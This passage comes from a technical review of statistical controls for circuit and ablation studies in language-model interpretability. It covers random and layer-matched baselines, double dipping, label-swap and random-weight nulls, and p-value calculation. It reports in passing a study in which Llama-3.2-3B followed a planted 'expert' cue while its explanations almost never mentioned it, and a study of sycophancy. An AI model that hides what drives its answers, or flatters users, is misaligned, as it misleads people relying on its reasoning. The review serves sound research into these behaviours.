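Later researchers have kept the comparison with random circuits, but often with simpler controls. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, gave every edge a random importance score and kept the highest-scoring ones. They did this with three random seeds and no significance test. To avoid depending on one circuit size, they measured faithfulness f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and calculated the area between f and its ideal value of 1:

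CMD = ∫ | 1 − f(C_k) | dk

Here k is the share of edges in the circuit, and lower scores are better. The random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75, while the best method for each pair of task and model scored between 0.00 and 0.18. With these ten sizes, a method that recovered none of the model's performance until it included every edge would score 0.75. So in most cases, random circuits recovered very little performance even when they included half of the model's edges.

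Such a weak baseline can still expose a bad method. Information flow routes, which keeps an edge when one unit's output closely resembles the next unit's input, scored worse than the random circuits in three of 11 cases. But we learn little about a reasonably good method when it beats random edges.

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) used random edges to test both sufficiency and necessity. They looked for circuits that help a model decide whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing, and in each of four models they chose the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness. These circuits were 85.6 to 93.5 percentage points more faithful than random ones, which recovered almost nothing. An empty circuit would therefore have been nearly as informative a control for sufficiency. The most important components were mostly MLP blocks,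 but most edges in these models connect to attention heads, so random circuits matched on component type would have been a harder test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also used random edge sets, and all 75 of its circuits beat all 100 of their controls.

Other studies have matched their controls more closely. Li and Subramani used type-matched control sets that also came from outside the circuit but didn't consist of paths. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) chose sets of heads using one group of prompts, then tested them on new prompts against random sets from the same layers.

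That study also shows that a circuit can outperform its controls and still be insufficient. On one type of prompt, the intact model had an average margin of +0.55 in favour of the right answer. Keeping only the circuit lowered this margin by 0.28, or about half, while keeping a random set of about the same size lowered it by 0.65 and keeping no heads lowered it by 0.69. Keeping only a larger set of 189 heads raised the margin to 0.89 above the intact model's.

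## Allowing for the search that found the circuit

A comparison with random circuits is fair if the researcher chose the circuit before measuring anything. Most researchers instead find a circuit by searching for components with large effects, which gives it an advantage over any random set. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping", because the researcher uses the same data to choose what to test and to test it. In its example, a treatment has no overall effect on a population of neurons, so the researchers group the neurons by their activity before the treatment. The quiet neurons then seem to become more active, but some were quiet only by chance at the first measurement and would probably have looked more active at the second even without the treatment.

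### What a search finds in pure noise

If no head in GPT-2 small mattered for a task, and the 144 measured effects were independent noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the largest effect would average about 2.6, the fifth largest about 1.9, and the top five together about 2.2. The mean effect of five randomly chosen heads would have a standard deviation of only 1/√5 = 0.45. The top five would therefore lie almost five standard deviations above a typical random set, even though none of them matters for the task.

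Comparing the top five with random sets on the same data is pointless, because the top five have the highest average of all 481 million possible sets of five. With 1,000 random draws, the p-value would be 0.001 for almost any network and task. Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because it brings the top five's average closer to zero but narrows the spread of the random sets in the same proportion.

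The more candidates a search tests, the larger the effect it finds by chance. The largest of 144 noise effects averages 2.6 standard deviations, while the largest of 11,611, the number of edges in GPT-2 small, averages about 3.9. A search that ablates whole sets has the same problem, because it keeps the best of all the sets it tries.

### Choosing on one dataset and testing on another

The simplest remedy is to choose the heads on one group of prompts and measure their effect on another. In the pure-noise example, the new measurements are unrelated to the old ones, so the five chosen heads average zero and about half of all random sets have a larger effect. Huang chose five heads this way, and the rankings of all 144 heads were almost identical in the two halves of the data, so the choice depended little on luck.

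Luck matters more when the data are limited. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) asked whether Mistral-7B's internal arrangement of demographic groups matches how those groups differ in opinion. For each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, Robbani correlated the distances between the head's outputs for different groups with the distances between the groups' answers in Pew surveys, then picked the best head for each way of defining the groups. To remove the effect of luck on the selection, Robbani also chose heads on three prompt templates and scored them on a fourth, and chose heads on half of the groups and scored them on the other half.

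| Groups defined by | Best head, same data | Best head, held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59 to 0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.58 to 0.63 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.41 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.32 |

The correlation for race and religion, the weakest result, fell the most on held-out data, by 29% to 53%, compared with 15% to 20% for age and party.

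Held-out prompts should differ from the original ones in more than their wording. If the two sets share templates, a head that responds to a quirk of one template will still pass the held-out test. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which studies heads that copy names, used one set of prompts to choose the heads, another to calculate the values that replaced their outputs, and a third to measure the effect. It also kept names and templates separate across the three sets.

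Testing heads on a different task from the one used to choose them is harder still. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, chose eight heads in Pythia-410M using only prompts made of repeated letters. They then ablated these heads while the model read 16 short reports and judged which of two states more of the reports supported. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points when they ablated random heads from the same layers. Ablating heads chosen on the reports task itself lowered accuracy by 15.2 points.

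### When held-out data is not enough

Held-out data removes luck, but heads also differ in stable ways that have nothing to do with the claimed mechanism, such as their depth and the size of their outputs. Let the heads' true effects have a variance of τ² and the measurement noise a variance of σ². If both are normally distributed, the share of the chosen heads' above-average effect that survives on new data is

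τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose both variances are 1 and no head has a special role in the task. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the top five average about 3.1 above the mean. Half of that is luck, so they average about 1.5 above the mean on held-out prompts. Random sets of five have a standard deviation of 0.63 there, so fewer than 1% of them do as well. The top five pass the test because they do have larger effects than most heads. But some heads will have larger effects than most in any network whose heads differ, so passing doesn't show that these five have a special role. A selection-matched null would reveal this, because the same search in a similar network without the mechanism would also find heads that average about 1.5 on held-out prompts.

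In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions claiming that an expert had picked a particular wrong answer. This cue made Llama-3.2-3B choose that answer 64 percentage points more often, but the model's explanations almost never mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the model still used the cue internally when it explained its answer.

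To test this, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction (a weighted combination of activations) that tracked which option the expert had supposedly picked. Erasing this direction is an ablation that removes one pattern from the residual stream instead of a whole head. Eftekharizadeh measured how much the erasure shifted the model's next-token probabilities at the start of the explanation, as a fraction of the shift that changing the cue itself would cause.

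On held-out questions, the direction reconstructed the differences between cues with an R² of 0.95, and erasing it had an effect of 0.28% (95% confidence interval: 0.22% to 0.35%), which is tiny but clearly above zero. Erasing it also had a larger effect than erasing a covariance-matched direction, a random direction drawn to vary across prompts in the way the model's activations typically do.

Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the option labels and fitted a new direction by the same procedure. Erasing that direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the original effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on the cue's identity. The two erasures removed similar amounts of activation, so they didn't simply differ in size. The null was not perfectly matched, because scrambling created many more distinct pairs of options than the real data contained. Eftekharizadeh also kept the layer fixed, so the null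 repeated the fitting but not the choice of layer. The remaining quarter or more of the effect may still be specific to the cue, but Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiment hasn't established this.

In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, testing on held-out data was enough to show that an apparent effect did not replicate. The effect of erasing the direction was 0.18% on the questions that Eftekharizadeh used to settle the design, with a confidence interval above zero. On the test questions it was −0.06%, with an interval that included zero.

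### Swapping labels within matched pairs

A selection-matched null needs data or a network without the mechanism, and swapping labels is one way to create such data. Li and colleagues used it to check their search. Their prompts contained 200 letters, each B or C, followed by 50 As, and asked the model for one of two words, "various" or "successful". Neither word was correct. The count effect is the change in the model's preference between the words when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150. The search for the heads behind this effect had three stages:

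1. Rank all 384 heads by how much their outputs directly contribute to the count effect, and keep 192.
2. Intervene on each of the 192 heads alone, and keep 48.
3. Build a set of up to 12 heads, adding at each step the head that most improves the score of the whole set.

A set scores well if ablating it removes the count effect, and if replacing its outputs with their averages over prompts that have the other count reproduces the effect.

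For the null, Li and colleagues paired each 50-B prompt with a 150-B prompt and swapped the labels "low" and "high" within each pair with probability one half. The prompts stayed the same, but the labels no longer carried any information about the number of Bs. They swapped labels separately in the data for choosing heads, for calculating replacement values and for measuring the final effect, then reran the entire search, repeating this process 99 times. The real search scored 2.69 and no swapped search reached that, so the p-value was 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 trials.

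Li and colleagues could run this test for only one of their four ways of ordering the letters, the random one. The other three allow only one prompt per count, so all 96 evaluation prompts for each count are identical. With a single distinct pair, swapping the labels reverses the sign of the count effect without changing its size, so they required at least eight distinct pairs. The held-out test is also weaker for those three orderings, because the prompts used to choose the heads are identical to those used to evaluate them.

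The p-value makes the result look stronger than it is. The score can't exceed the size of the count effect, which was about 3.2 for random orderings in the main experiment. After random swaps in 96 distinct pairs, the average count effect would typically be about 3.2/√96 = 0.33, or a little more, so no search could have scored close to 2.69 on the swapped data. Rejecting this null shows that the number of Bs affects the model's preference and that the chosen heads carry much of the effect, but not that the heads are unusual.

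The comparison with random heads in the same layers is better evidence for that. In the main experiment, ablating the chosen heads removed 87% of the count effect, while ablating random ones removed 7%. A harder test, matched for selection, would choose heads using swapped labels and then ablate those heads on correctly labelled prompts. Li and colleagues include this comparison as a diagnostic, but they compute their p-value from the swapped scores.

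### Why the null must repeat every step

Shuffling or swapping labels works because, if the labels have nothing to do with the data, the real labelling is one of many equally likely ones. Running the same search on every labelling then makes the real result equally likely to take any rank. The argument fails if the researcher searches with the real labels but tests only the winning circuit on shuffled labels, because the real result is then the best of several attempts while each shuffled result comes from a single attempt.

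*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) measured the resulting error in simulated health studies, which try to predict an outcome such as depression from phone or wrist-sensor data. Each simulated study had 40 participants and no real effect. Alve compared one, four or eight candidate pipelines (combinations of data processing and prediction model), then tested the chosen pipeline's result at the 5% level in two ways.

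| Candidate pipelines | False positives, winner only | False positives, search repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| 8 | 0.240 | 0.040 |

With eight candidates, repeating the search raised the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores from 0.667 to 0.719, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Testing only the selected candidate therefore set the threshold about 0.05 too low.

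Each rate comes from only 25 to 30 simulated studies. The 0.24 is 6 false positives in 25 studies, and a sound 5% test would produce 6 or more about 0.1% of the time. The 0.10 is 3 in 30, and a sound test would produce 3 or more 19% of the time, so the simulations establish the problem for eight candidates but not for four. Circuit searches usually compare hundreds or thousands of candidates.

Alve also points out that repeating an analysis can't correct for choices the researcher made while developing it. Someone who tried three search algorithms and two kinds of ablation before settling on one combination has searched among six pipelines, so a null that repeats only the final one will be too lenient. The researcher has to include the other five in every repetition or confirm the result on data that wasn't used to make the choice.

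### Taking the maximum over all locations

When a search only picks the highest-scoring of many locations, the null can be simpler. The researcher shuffles the labels, scores every location, and records the highest score. Repeating this gives the distribution of the highest score expected by chance. Comparing the actual highest score with this distribution is called a maximum-statistic test.

Robbani shuffled the labels of the demographic groups repeatedly and recorded the highest correlation among the 1,024 heads each time. The 95th percentile of these maxima was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on how Robbani defined the groups. A correlation of 0.4 would be striking in a head chosen in advance, but is close to what a search of this size can find in shuffled data. The highest correlation with the real labels exceeded the 95th percentile for shuffled labels in all six cases. The p-value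 was below 0.0005 in four of them, 0.0025 for race and ideology, and 0.0155 for race and religion.

With 144 independent noise effects, the 5% threshold for the largest is about 3.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for a single head. The effects of real heads are often correlated, which leaves fewer independent chances of a fluke and lowers the right threshold. Shuffling all the heads together preserves these correlations and so gives the right threshold, whereas a correction that assumes independence would be too strict.

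Researchers can apply the same idea to interventions by flipping signs. Robbani replaced the outputs of all the heads in one layer with their outputs for a different demographic group, repeating this for each of the 32 layers and 12 pairs of groups. If no layer has a systematic effect, each pair's result is equally likely to be positive or negative. Flipping a pair's sign in every layer at once preserves the correlations between layers, and with 12 pairs there are only 4,096 patterns of flips, so researchers can try them all. But this null is self-contained, so with enough data almost any ablation will refute it.

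*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) groups examples by which of the model's many experts process them, then looks for structure among the attention heads in each group. To check that the results depended on this grouping, the study repeated the analysis with random groups and kept the highest score from each repetition. It did this only ten times, so the p-value can't fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, and ten maxima are too few to describe the upper tail of the distribution well.

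### Searching a network with random weights

Instead of changing the labels, a researcher can change the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same interpretability method on copies of the network with randomised weights. Let T be the score of the explanation found in the trained network, and T₁ to T_B the scores of the explanations found in B randomised ones. The p-value is

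p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T_b ≥ T) / (B + 1)

This is the formula for control sets from earlier, except that each draw now includes a whole new search.

The error in the original salmon study was easy to fix because it came from testing many brain locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper focuses more on patterns that are stable and far above chance but appear in any network with the same architecture. One of its experiments used probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, did much better than guessing in tenfold cross-validation, which tests on held-out sentences. But none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 randomly reinitialised copies. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only probes on the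 middle layers did better than those on the random networks.

Random networks do well on these tasks because the words carry much of the information and random layers preserve some of it. In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The input embeddings of Pythia-160m gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to 0.38, and the final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones. The comparison with random networks therefore separates what training added from what was already in the input.

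The paper nevertheless calls correcting these errors "a low bar". Beating random networks shows the result depends on training, but not that the proposed explanation is the right one, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found 85 perfect circuits in one tiny network. The first paper also suggests less drastic changes, such as reinitialising a single block, rotating the activations at random, or using a checkpoint from partway through training. Reinitialising one block can show whether a finding depends on what that block learned.

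How the weights are randomised also matters. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored each feature by whether a language model could use a short description of it to recognise where it was active. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially in larger models. On other measures, random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights came closer to the trained results than the model's initial weights did. They suspect that the scale of the weights explains this, in which case a null with the wrong scale is easier to beat.

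Training did change the features in a way their scores didn't measure. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random networks they mostly remained tied to one or a few. Other methods do distinguish trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for 175 interpretable features in randomised versions of three models. In two of the models, no features reached the threshold, and in the third, 11 did. However, the study used only one random seed, so it can't show how much the count varies between random networks.

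### Baselines that are too easy to beat

Shuffling can destroy too much structure, which makes the baseline too easy to beat. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) tested whether small networks trained to solve physics equations, such as the Burgers equation for fluid flow, encode the separate terms of those equations in their activations. Each term varies smoothly over space and time, as do the activations of any network of this kind, trained or not, so the two can easily correlate by chance. Shuffling a term's values across the grid turns it into noise that no smooth activation can follow, so the real term will almost always look significant. Every term and other physical quantity they tested beat its shuffled version by more than five standard deviations.

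Patil and colleagues therefore used other networks as the null. For each of the main equations, they ran the same analysis on five untrained networks and 15 networks trained on other equations. A probe on the network trained on the Burgers equation recovered that equation's diffusion term with an R² of 0.66, while 95% of the null networks scored below 0.08. They then predicted five results for three new equations before training any networks on them, and all five were correct.

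The same danger exists for circuits. Suppose prompts come from a few templates and the model's score differs between templates. Shuffling labels across all prompts breaks both the mechanism and the link between template and score, so the search on real labels may beat the searches on shuffled labels just because it found heads that respond to templates. Swapping labels only within pairs from the same template avoids this.

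Random networks can also be too easy to beat for another reason. An untrained GPT-2 small can't complete the sentence about Mary and John, so its accuracy is near zero and no ablation can lower it much. The trained network will therefore always show a larger drop in a necessity test scored by accuracy. Heap and colleagues had this problem with a metric that measures how much replacing activations raises a model's loss. The metric was meaningless for random networks because their loss was very poor whatever the activations. Faithfulness is a better score for this null because it compares a circuit with its own network, even if that network does nothing useful.

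For necessity, a fairer null is a network that works but never learned the task, like the networks that Patil and colleagues trained on other equations. Training a comparable language model without one ability is rarely practical, but researchers can instead search the trained model for the heads behind an arbitrary response. Li and colleagues repeated their search for seven pairs of answer words, including "cat" and "dog", which have no meaningful connection with counting Bs. For every pair, the search found a small set of heads (4.5 to 7.5 on average) whose ablation removed 64% to 86% of the count effect, while ablating random heads from the same layers removed 5% to 8%. This search therefore normally finds a compact set with a large effect, even for an arbitrary response. A researcher who claims that a circuit implements a particular task should show that it does better than the sets found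 for arbitrary responses.

### What repeating the search costs

Li and colleagues' search tests 192 heads one at a time and then up to 48 + 47 + … + 37 = 510 sets, or about 700 candidates. Running it once on the real labels and 99 times on swapped ones means testing about 70,000 candidates, each with several interventions on a whole batch of prompts. This is feasible for a model with 410 million parameters, but the compute needed grows quickly with larger models and longer searches.

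A faster search reduces the compute needed for each repetition. As *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) notes, methods that estimate effects from gradients are much more efficient than intervening on components step by step. The researcher has to use the same method for the real search and the null, because comparing a slow, careful search on the real data with quick ones on shuffled data would favour the real result.

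If the search ranks components by their individual effects, the researcher needs to run the model only once for each component and prompt. For 144 heads and 1,000 prompts, that is 144,000 ablated runs. The researcher can store the results in a table and then shuffle labels or flip signs thousands of times with simple arithmetic. A search that builds sets jointly can't reuse the table, because shuffling the labels changes which sets it tries.

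The number of repetitions can also be small. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the p-value is valid for any number of random networks, and that 20 are enough to reach 0.048. Randomising an existing model needs no retraining, and rotating its activations or reinitialising one block takes little more compute than running the model. A researcher who plans 99 repetitions can stop early once five have matched the real result, because the final p-value can then be no lower than 6/100 = 0.06.

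When even a few full searches would take too much compute, the researcher can keep the shortlist from the real search and repeat only the last stage on shuffled labels. Alve's simulations show that a pass on this test is unreliable because the null leaves out part of the selection. A failure is more informative, because a full search on shuffled labels would usually find sets at least as good as those from a partial search. A circuit that can't beat the partial null is therefore unlikely to beat the full one.

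## Running the ablations and calculating significance

An ablation test with a suitable null hypothesis and well-matched controls can still give a wrong result if there are errors in the code or the significance calculation. Huang's audit of GPT-2 small began with existing ablation code that nobody had checked. Each prompt in the audit lists four random words, then repeats the list without the last word. The right answer after "river table green paper. river table green" is "paper". Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 of these prompts and tested them on another 100.

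### Zeroing the right numbers

Each head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers per token. The attention block joins the outputs of its 12 heads into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a matrix called the output projection. Each of the 768 numbers in the result can mix contributions from all 12 heads, so removing one head requires zeroing its 64 numbers before the multiplication. The code that Huang audited zeroed 64 numbers after the multiplication, which removed a small part of every head's contribution and left most of the intended head's contribution in place.

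Huang ran both versions on the same prompts. Across the 144 heads, the two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. Two unrelated rankings would usually show no overlap either, since two random sets of five share no heads 84% of the time. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again shared no heads.

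This error is easy to miss because the faulty code still changes the model's output and produces a ranking. Huang's corrected code therefore checks before the experiment that the ablation zeroes the requested head's numbers and no others, and that the model's original output returns when the ablation is switched off.

### Measuring damage that accuracy misses

GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly and none of the addition problems that Huang used as a second task. An ablation therefore could not lower accuracy on the addition problems. It could lower accuracy on the copying task, but it could also do considerable damage without changing that accuracy.

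The log-probability of the right word averaged −0.83 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. Ablating one of the five chosen heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which reduces the probability to about 29%. A word with a probability of 29% can still be the model's first choice, because the rest is spread over some 50,000 other tokens, and in that case accuracy would stay the same.

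Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found the same problem in larger models. The study covers four tasks and three models that use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. In one experiment on OLMoE, ablating five heads reduced the model's margin in favour of the right name in the sentence about Mary and John from 3.95 to 0.95. This margin is the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so the heads would have looked irrelevant if accuracy had been the only measure.

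A few prompts with very improbable answers can dominate the average change in log-probability. A fall in probability from 0.01% to 0.0001% counts for 4.6 nats, slightly more than a fall from 90% to 1%, although only the second is likely to change the model's answer. It is best to report accuracy as well, and to check that the median effect is close to the mean.

### From control sets to a p-value

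Three of Huang's five target heads are in layer 0, one is in layer 1 and one is in layer 11. Huang drew 1,000 control sets of five heads from the whole model and another 1,000 with the same number of heads in each layer as the target set. The layer-matched sets excluded all five target heads.

| Heads | Average effect on new prompts | Middle 90% of control sets |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 nats | – |
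| Random sets | 0.029 nats | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched sets | 0.051 nats | 0.001 to 0.098 |

Matching on layer hardly changed the result. The gap between the target set and the controls shrank from 0.383 to 0.361 nats, and none of the 2,000 control sets reached 0.412.

To turn such a count into a p-value, let B be the number of controls and k the number that score at least as high as the target set. If the target set were just another draw from the same pool, its score would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks. At most k controls match or beat it when it takes one of the top k + 1 ranks, so

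p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

For Huang's controls this gives 1/1,001, or 0.001.

It may seem more natural to use k/B, the share of controls that did at least as well. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why this is wrong. Let q be the share of all possible controls that match or beat the target. If the null hypothesis is true, q is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For a given q, the count k follows a binomial distribution, and averaging over q gives

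P(k) = ∫₀¹ C(B, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ᴮ⁻ᵏ dq = 1 / (B + 1)

Here C(B, k) is the number of ways to choose k controls from B. Every count from 0 to B is therefore equally likely. With ten controls, a target set that is no different in kind from them still beats all ten one time in 11, and k/B then gives a p-value of zero. Although k/B is an unbiased estimate of q, using it as a p-value ignores the error in that estimate.

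| Control sets | Lowest possible p-value | False positives at the 5% level with k/B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 0.091 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 0.048 | 9.5% |
| 99 | 0.010 | 5.0% |
| 250 | 0.004 | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 5.1% |

With ten controls, the p-value can't fall below 0.09, however large the effect. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* used five, and its criteria allowed up to 20% of them to do as much damage as the candidate circuit. The p-value is 0.33 if one of the five does that much damage and 0.17 if none do.

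The same study also required a z-score (the distance from the controls' mean, in standard deviations) of at least 1.8. A z-score can imply a smaller p-value than the count allows, but only if the controls are normally distributed. If they are, and the standard deviation comes from five draws, a z-score of 1.8 gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.09 and a z-score of 5 about 0.005. The study's dense models all passed with at least one z-score above 5, so the assumption matters a lot. It failed badly for Borobia and colleagues, who found that one of five random sets of layers was hundreds of times as harmful as the others.

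More controls also make the p-value less dependent on luck. If 5% of all possible sets match or beat the target, the p-value will usually fall between 0.02 and 0.10 with 100 draws, and between 0.04 and 0.06 with 1,000.

These calculations assume that the draws are mostly different sets. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact when the draws are all distinct and don't include the original. Strict matching can violate this condition. A target set of three heads in a 12-head layer has only 84 possible controls in that layer. If a researcher draws 1,000 times from these 84 and no control matches the target's effect, the formula gives 0.001. But the researcher has compared the target with at most 84 different sets, so the p-value should be 1/85, or 0.012. When the pool is this small, testing every set once is better. Huang's layer-matched pool contains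 84 × 11 × 11 = 10,164 possible sets, so repeats made little difference.

### Averaging single heads or ablating them together

Huang stored the 144 single-head effects and calculated each control's score by averaging five of them. Scoring the 2,000 controls this way took almost no extra compute, but it left the five heads' joint effect untested.

For two heads a and b, the joint effect is

E(a, b) = E(a) + E(b) + I(a, b)

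where I is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that the single effects don't predict. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that a larger set has one such term for every subset of two or more components. Five heads have 26 of these subsets. If all 26 terms were zero, ablating Huang's five heads together would lower the log-probability by 5 × 0.412 = 2.06 nats, taking the right word's probability from 44% to about 6%. The audit's data can't show whether it would.

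Ablating heads together has a larger effect than the sum of their individual effects when the heads compensate for one another. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small. Three "name mover" heads write the right name to the output, and eight backup heads can do the same job. The intact model's margin in favour of the right name was 2.57.

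| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The three name movers contribute 2.52 to the margin directly, but removing them lowers it by only 0.28 because other heads compensate. The backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the model's other 133 heads rises by about as much, from −0.77 to 0.39. Removing the name movers and the backups together prevents much of this compensation. For random sets of the same size, the effect of removing the whole set was roughly the sum of the effects of removing each head alone, so a test based on averages would understate how unusual these eleven heads are as a group.

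Damage can also compound when the heads aren't copies of one another, because each ablation may leave later components with inputs they handle less well. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models, the effects of ablating ten heads were roughly additive for one type of sycophancy but compounded for two others. Ablating the heads together had 0.96 times the summed effect of the separate ablations for the first type, and 1.27 to 1.48 times for the other two.

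Heads that work in a chain show the opposite pattern, because ablating any one of them already breaks the chain. In the IOI circuit, some heads detect that a name occurs twice and pass its position to others, which steer the model away from that name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs with one head from each group, and ablating both heads always had a smaller effect than the sum of their individual effects. Averages would overstate the strength of such a chain.

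Interactions between the circuit and the rest of the model can be even larger. When the same study replaced heads' outputs with those from a prompt containing three different names, replacing the circuit's 26 heads lowered the margin by 4.75, but replacing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing the other 118 heads lowered the margin by 1.44 if the circuit was intact, but raised it by about 1.08 if the circuit's heads had also been replaced.

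Joint ablation requires a separate run of the model for every control set. For Huang's design, that means 2,000 runs over the held-out prompts instead of 144. This still takes little compute in a small model, since the whole audit took 199 seconds on a laptop processor. A researcher with a larger model could use averages to select heads and joint ablation to test them. With 99 joint controls, the test requires 100 runs, fewer than the 144 needed to ablate each head once, and can reach a p-value of 0.01. But the target set and the controls must have the same kind of score, because comparing a target's joint effect with the controls' averages would make almost any set look unusually important.

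### Ratios to a control that does almost nothing

Xu picked heads by what they attend to, ablated them together, and compared the effect with that of ablating other heads from the same layers. At first, each comparison used only one control draw. In OLMo, ablating five "S-Inhibition" heads, which attend to the repeated name, lowered accuracy on the Mary and John task by 32 points, while ablating the control heads raised it by 5. Xu described the advantage over the control as "essentially infinite". With ten draws, the controls lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average and the advantage became 4.8-fold, though a later list in the paper still gives it as infinite.

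The table shows this result and four others from the ten-draw comparison. Drops are in percentage points, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation across the ten controls.

| Model and task | Drop, target heads | Drop, controls | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, right name | 32 | 6.6 ± 9.3 | 4.8 | 25 |
| OLMoE, right name | 18 | 0.5 ± 5.1 | 34 | 17.5 |
| Pythia, later year | 69 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | infinite | 69 |
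| OLMo, next in sequence | 81 | 57.5 ± 18.1 | 1.4 | 23 |
| Pythia, next in sequence | 38 | 21.0 ± 29.5 | 1.8 | 17 |

The OLMo heads have the larger advantage in percentage points, even though their ratio is 4.8 rather than 34. The ratio of 34 depends almost entirely on how close the controls' average happened to be to zero. With ten draws and a standard deviation of 5.1, the 95% confidence interval for that average runs from a drop of about 4 points to a rise of about 3. The true ratio could be as low as 4, and if the controls do no harm on average, the ratio is meaningless.

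The ratio can be infinite even when the effect is small. Ablating OLMo's heads for the later-year task lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, but ablating the controls lowered it by 0.0, so this ratio would be infinite too. The intact models scored 99.6% on that task, so ablating some of the controls may have done damage that accuracy was too coarse to show.

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) had the same difficulty with interactions. It ablated attention heads and MLP neurons in medical language models, separately and together, and divided each interaction by the sum of the separate effects. The largest ratio, 0.678, came from a small interaction (0.122) divided by a small sum (0.180). The largest interaction, −1.806, had a ratio of only −0.237. The paper therefore bases its conclusion on the undivided interaction.

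Layer 0 causes a different problem. All five of OLMo's heads for continuing sequences, such as the days of the week, were in layer 0, and so were their controls. Ablating any five heads there tends to be very harmful, and the controls' results varied widely. With one draw of control heads, ablating the target heads seemed twice as harmful as ablating the controls, but with ten draws the ratio fell to 1.4. Ablating the target heads also reduced accuracy from 80.5% to zero, so accuracy couldn't have shown a larger gap, though a logit or log-probability score could have.

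Pythia's controls on this task ranged from a drop of 73 points to a rise of 1. Xu attributes this spread to layer 0 too, but none of Pythia's five target heads is in layer 0, so none of the control heads are either. A few important heads in other layers must have caused it. At least one control did more damage than the target heads, so the p-value is at least 2/11, or about 0.18.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* recommends at least five draws when the control's effect is large or surprising, and describes one as adequate when the effect is small. But one draw can't show how much the controls vary. For the OLMoE heads in the table, the first control lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, but the standard deviation across ten controls was 5.1 points.

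Scores can vary between random sets by much more than the effects under study. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, forced sets of 100 heads in a vision-language model to attend to one part of an image and measured how far this moved the model's answer in the same direction. Sets selected by researchers' methods scored between −0.30 and 0.17. Individual random sets from the same layers scored between −0.34 and 0.84. Two earlier studies of such heads each used one random set as their baseline.

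The safest measure of effect size is the difference between the target and the average control, in the original units. To compare tasks, researchers can divide this difference by the intact model's score, as Li and Subramani do. That score is rarely close to zero. Dividing by the controls' standard deviation is less reliable because it can be close to zero. For Pythia on the later-year task, it rounded to 0.0.

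### Using the same replacement for target and controls

A researcher must also replace the controls' outputs in the same way as the target set's. In Li and Janson's results for GPT-2 small, zero ablation typically did about three times as much damage as mean ablation. If a researcher zeroed the target heads but replaced the controls' outputs with their averages, ablating ordinary target heads could seem to do about three times as much damage as ablating the controls.

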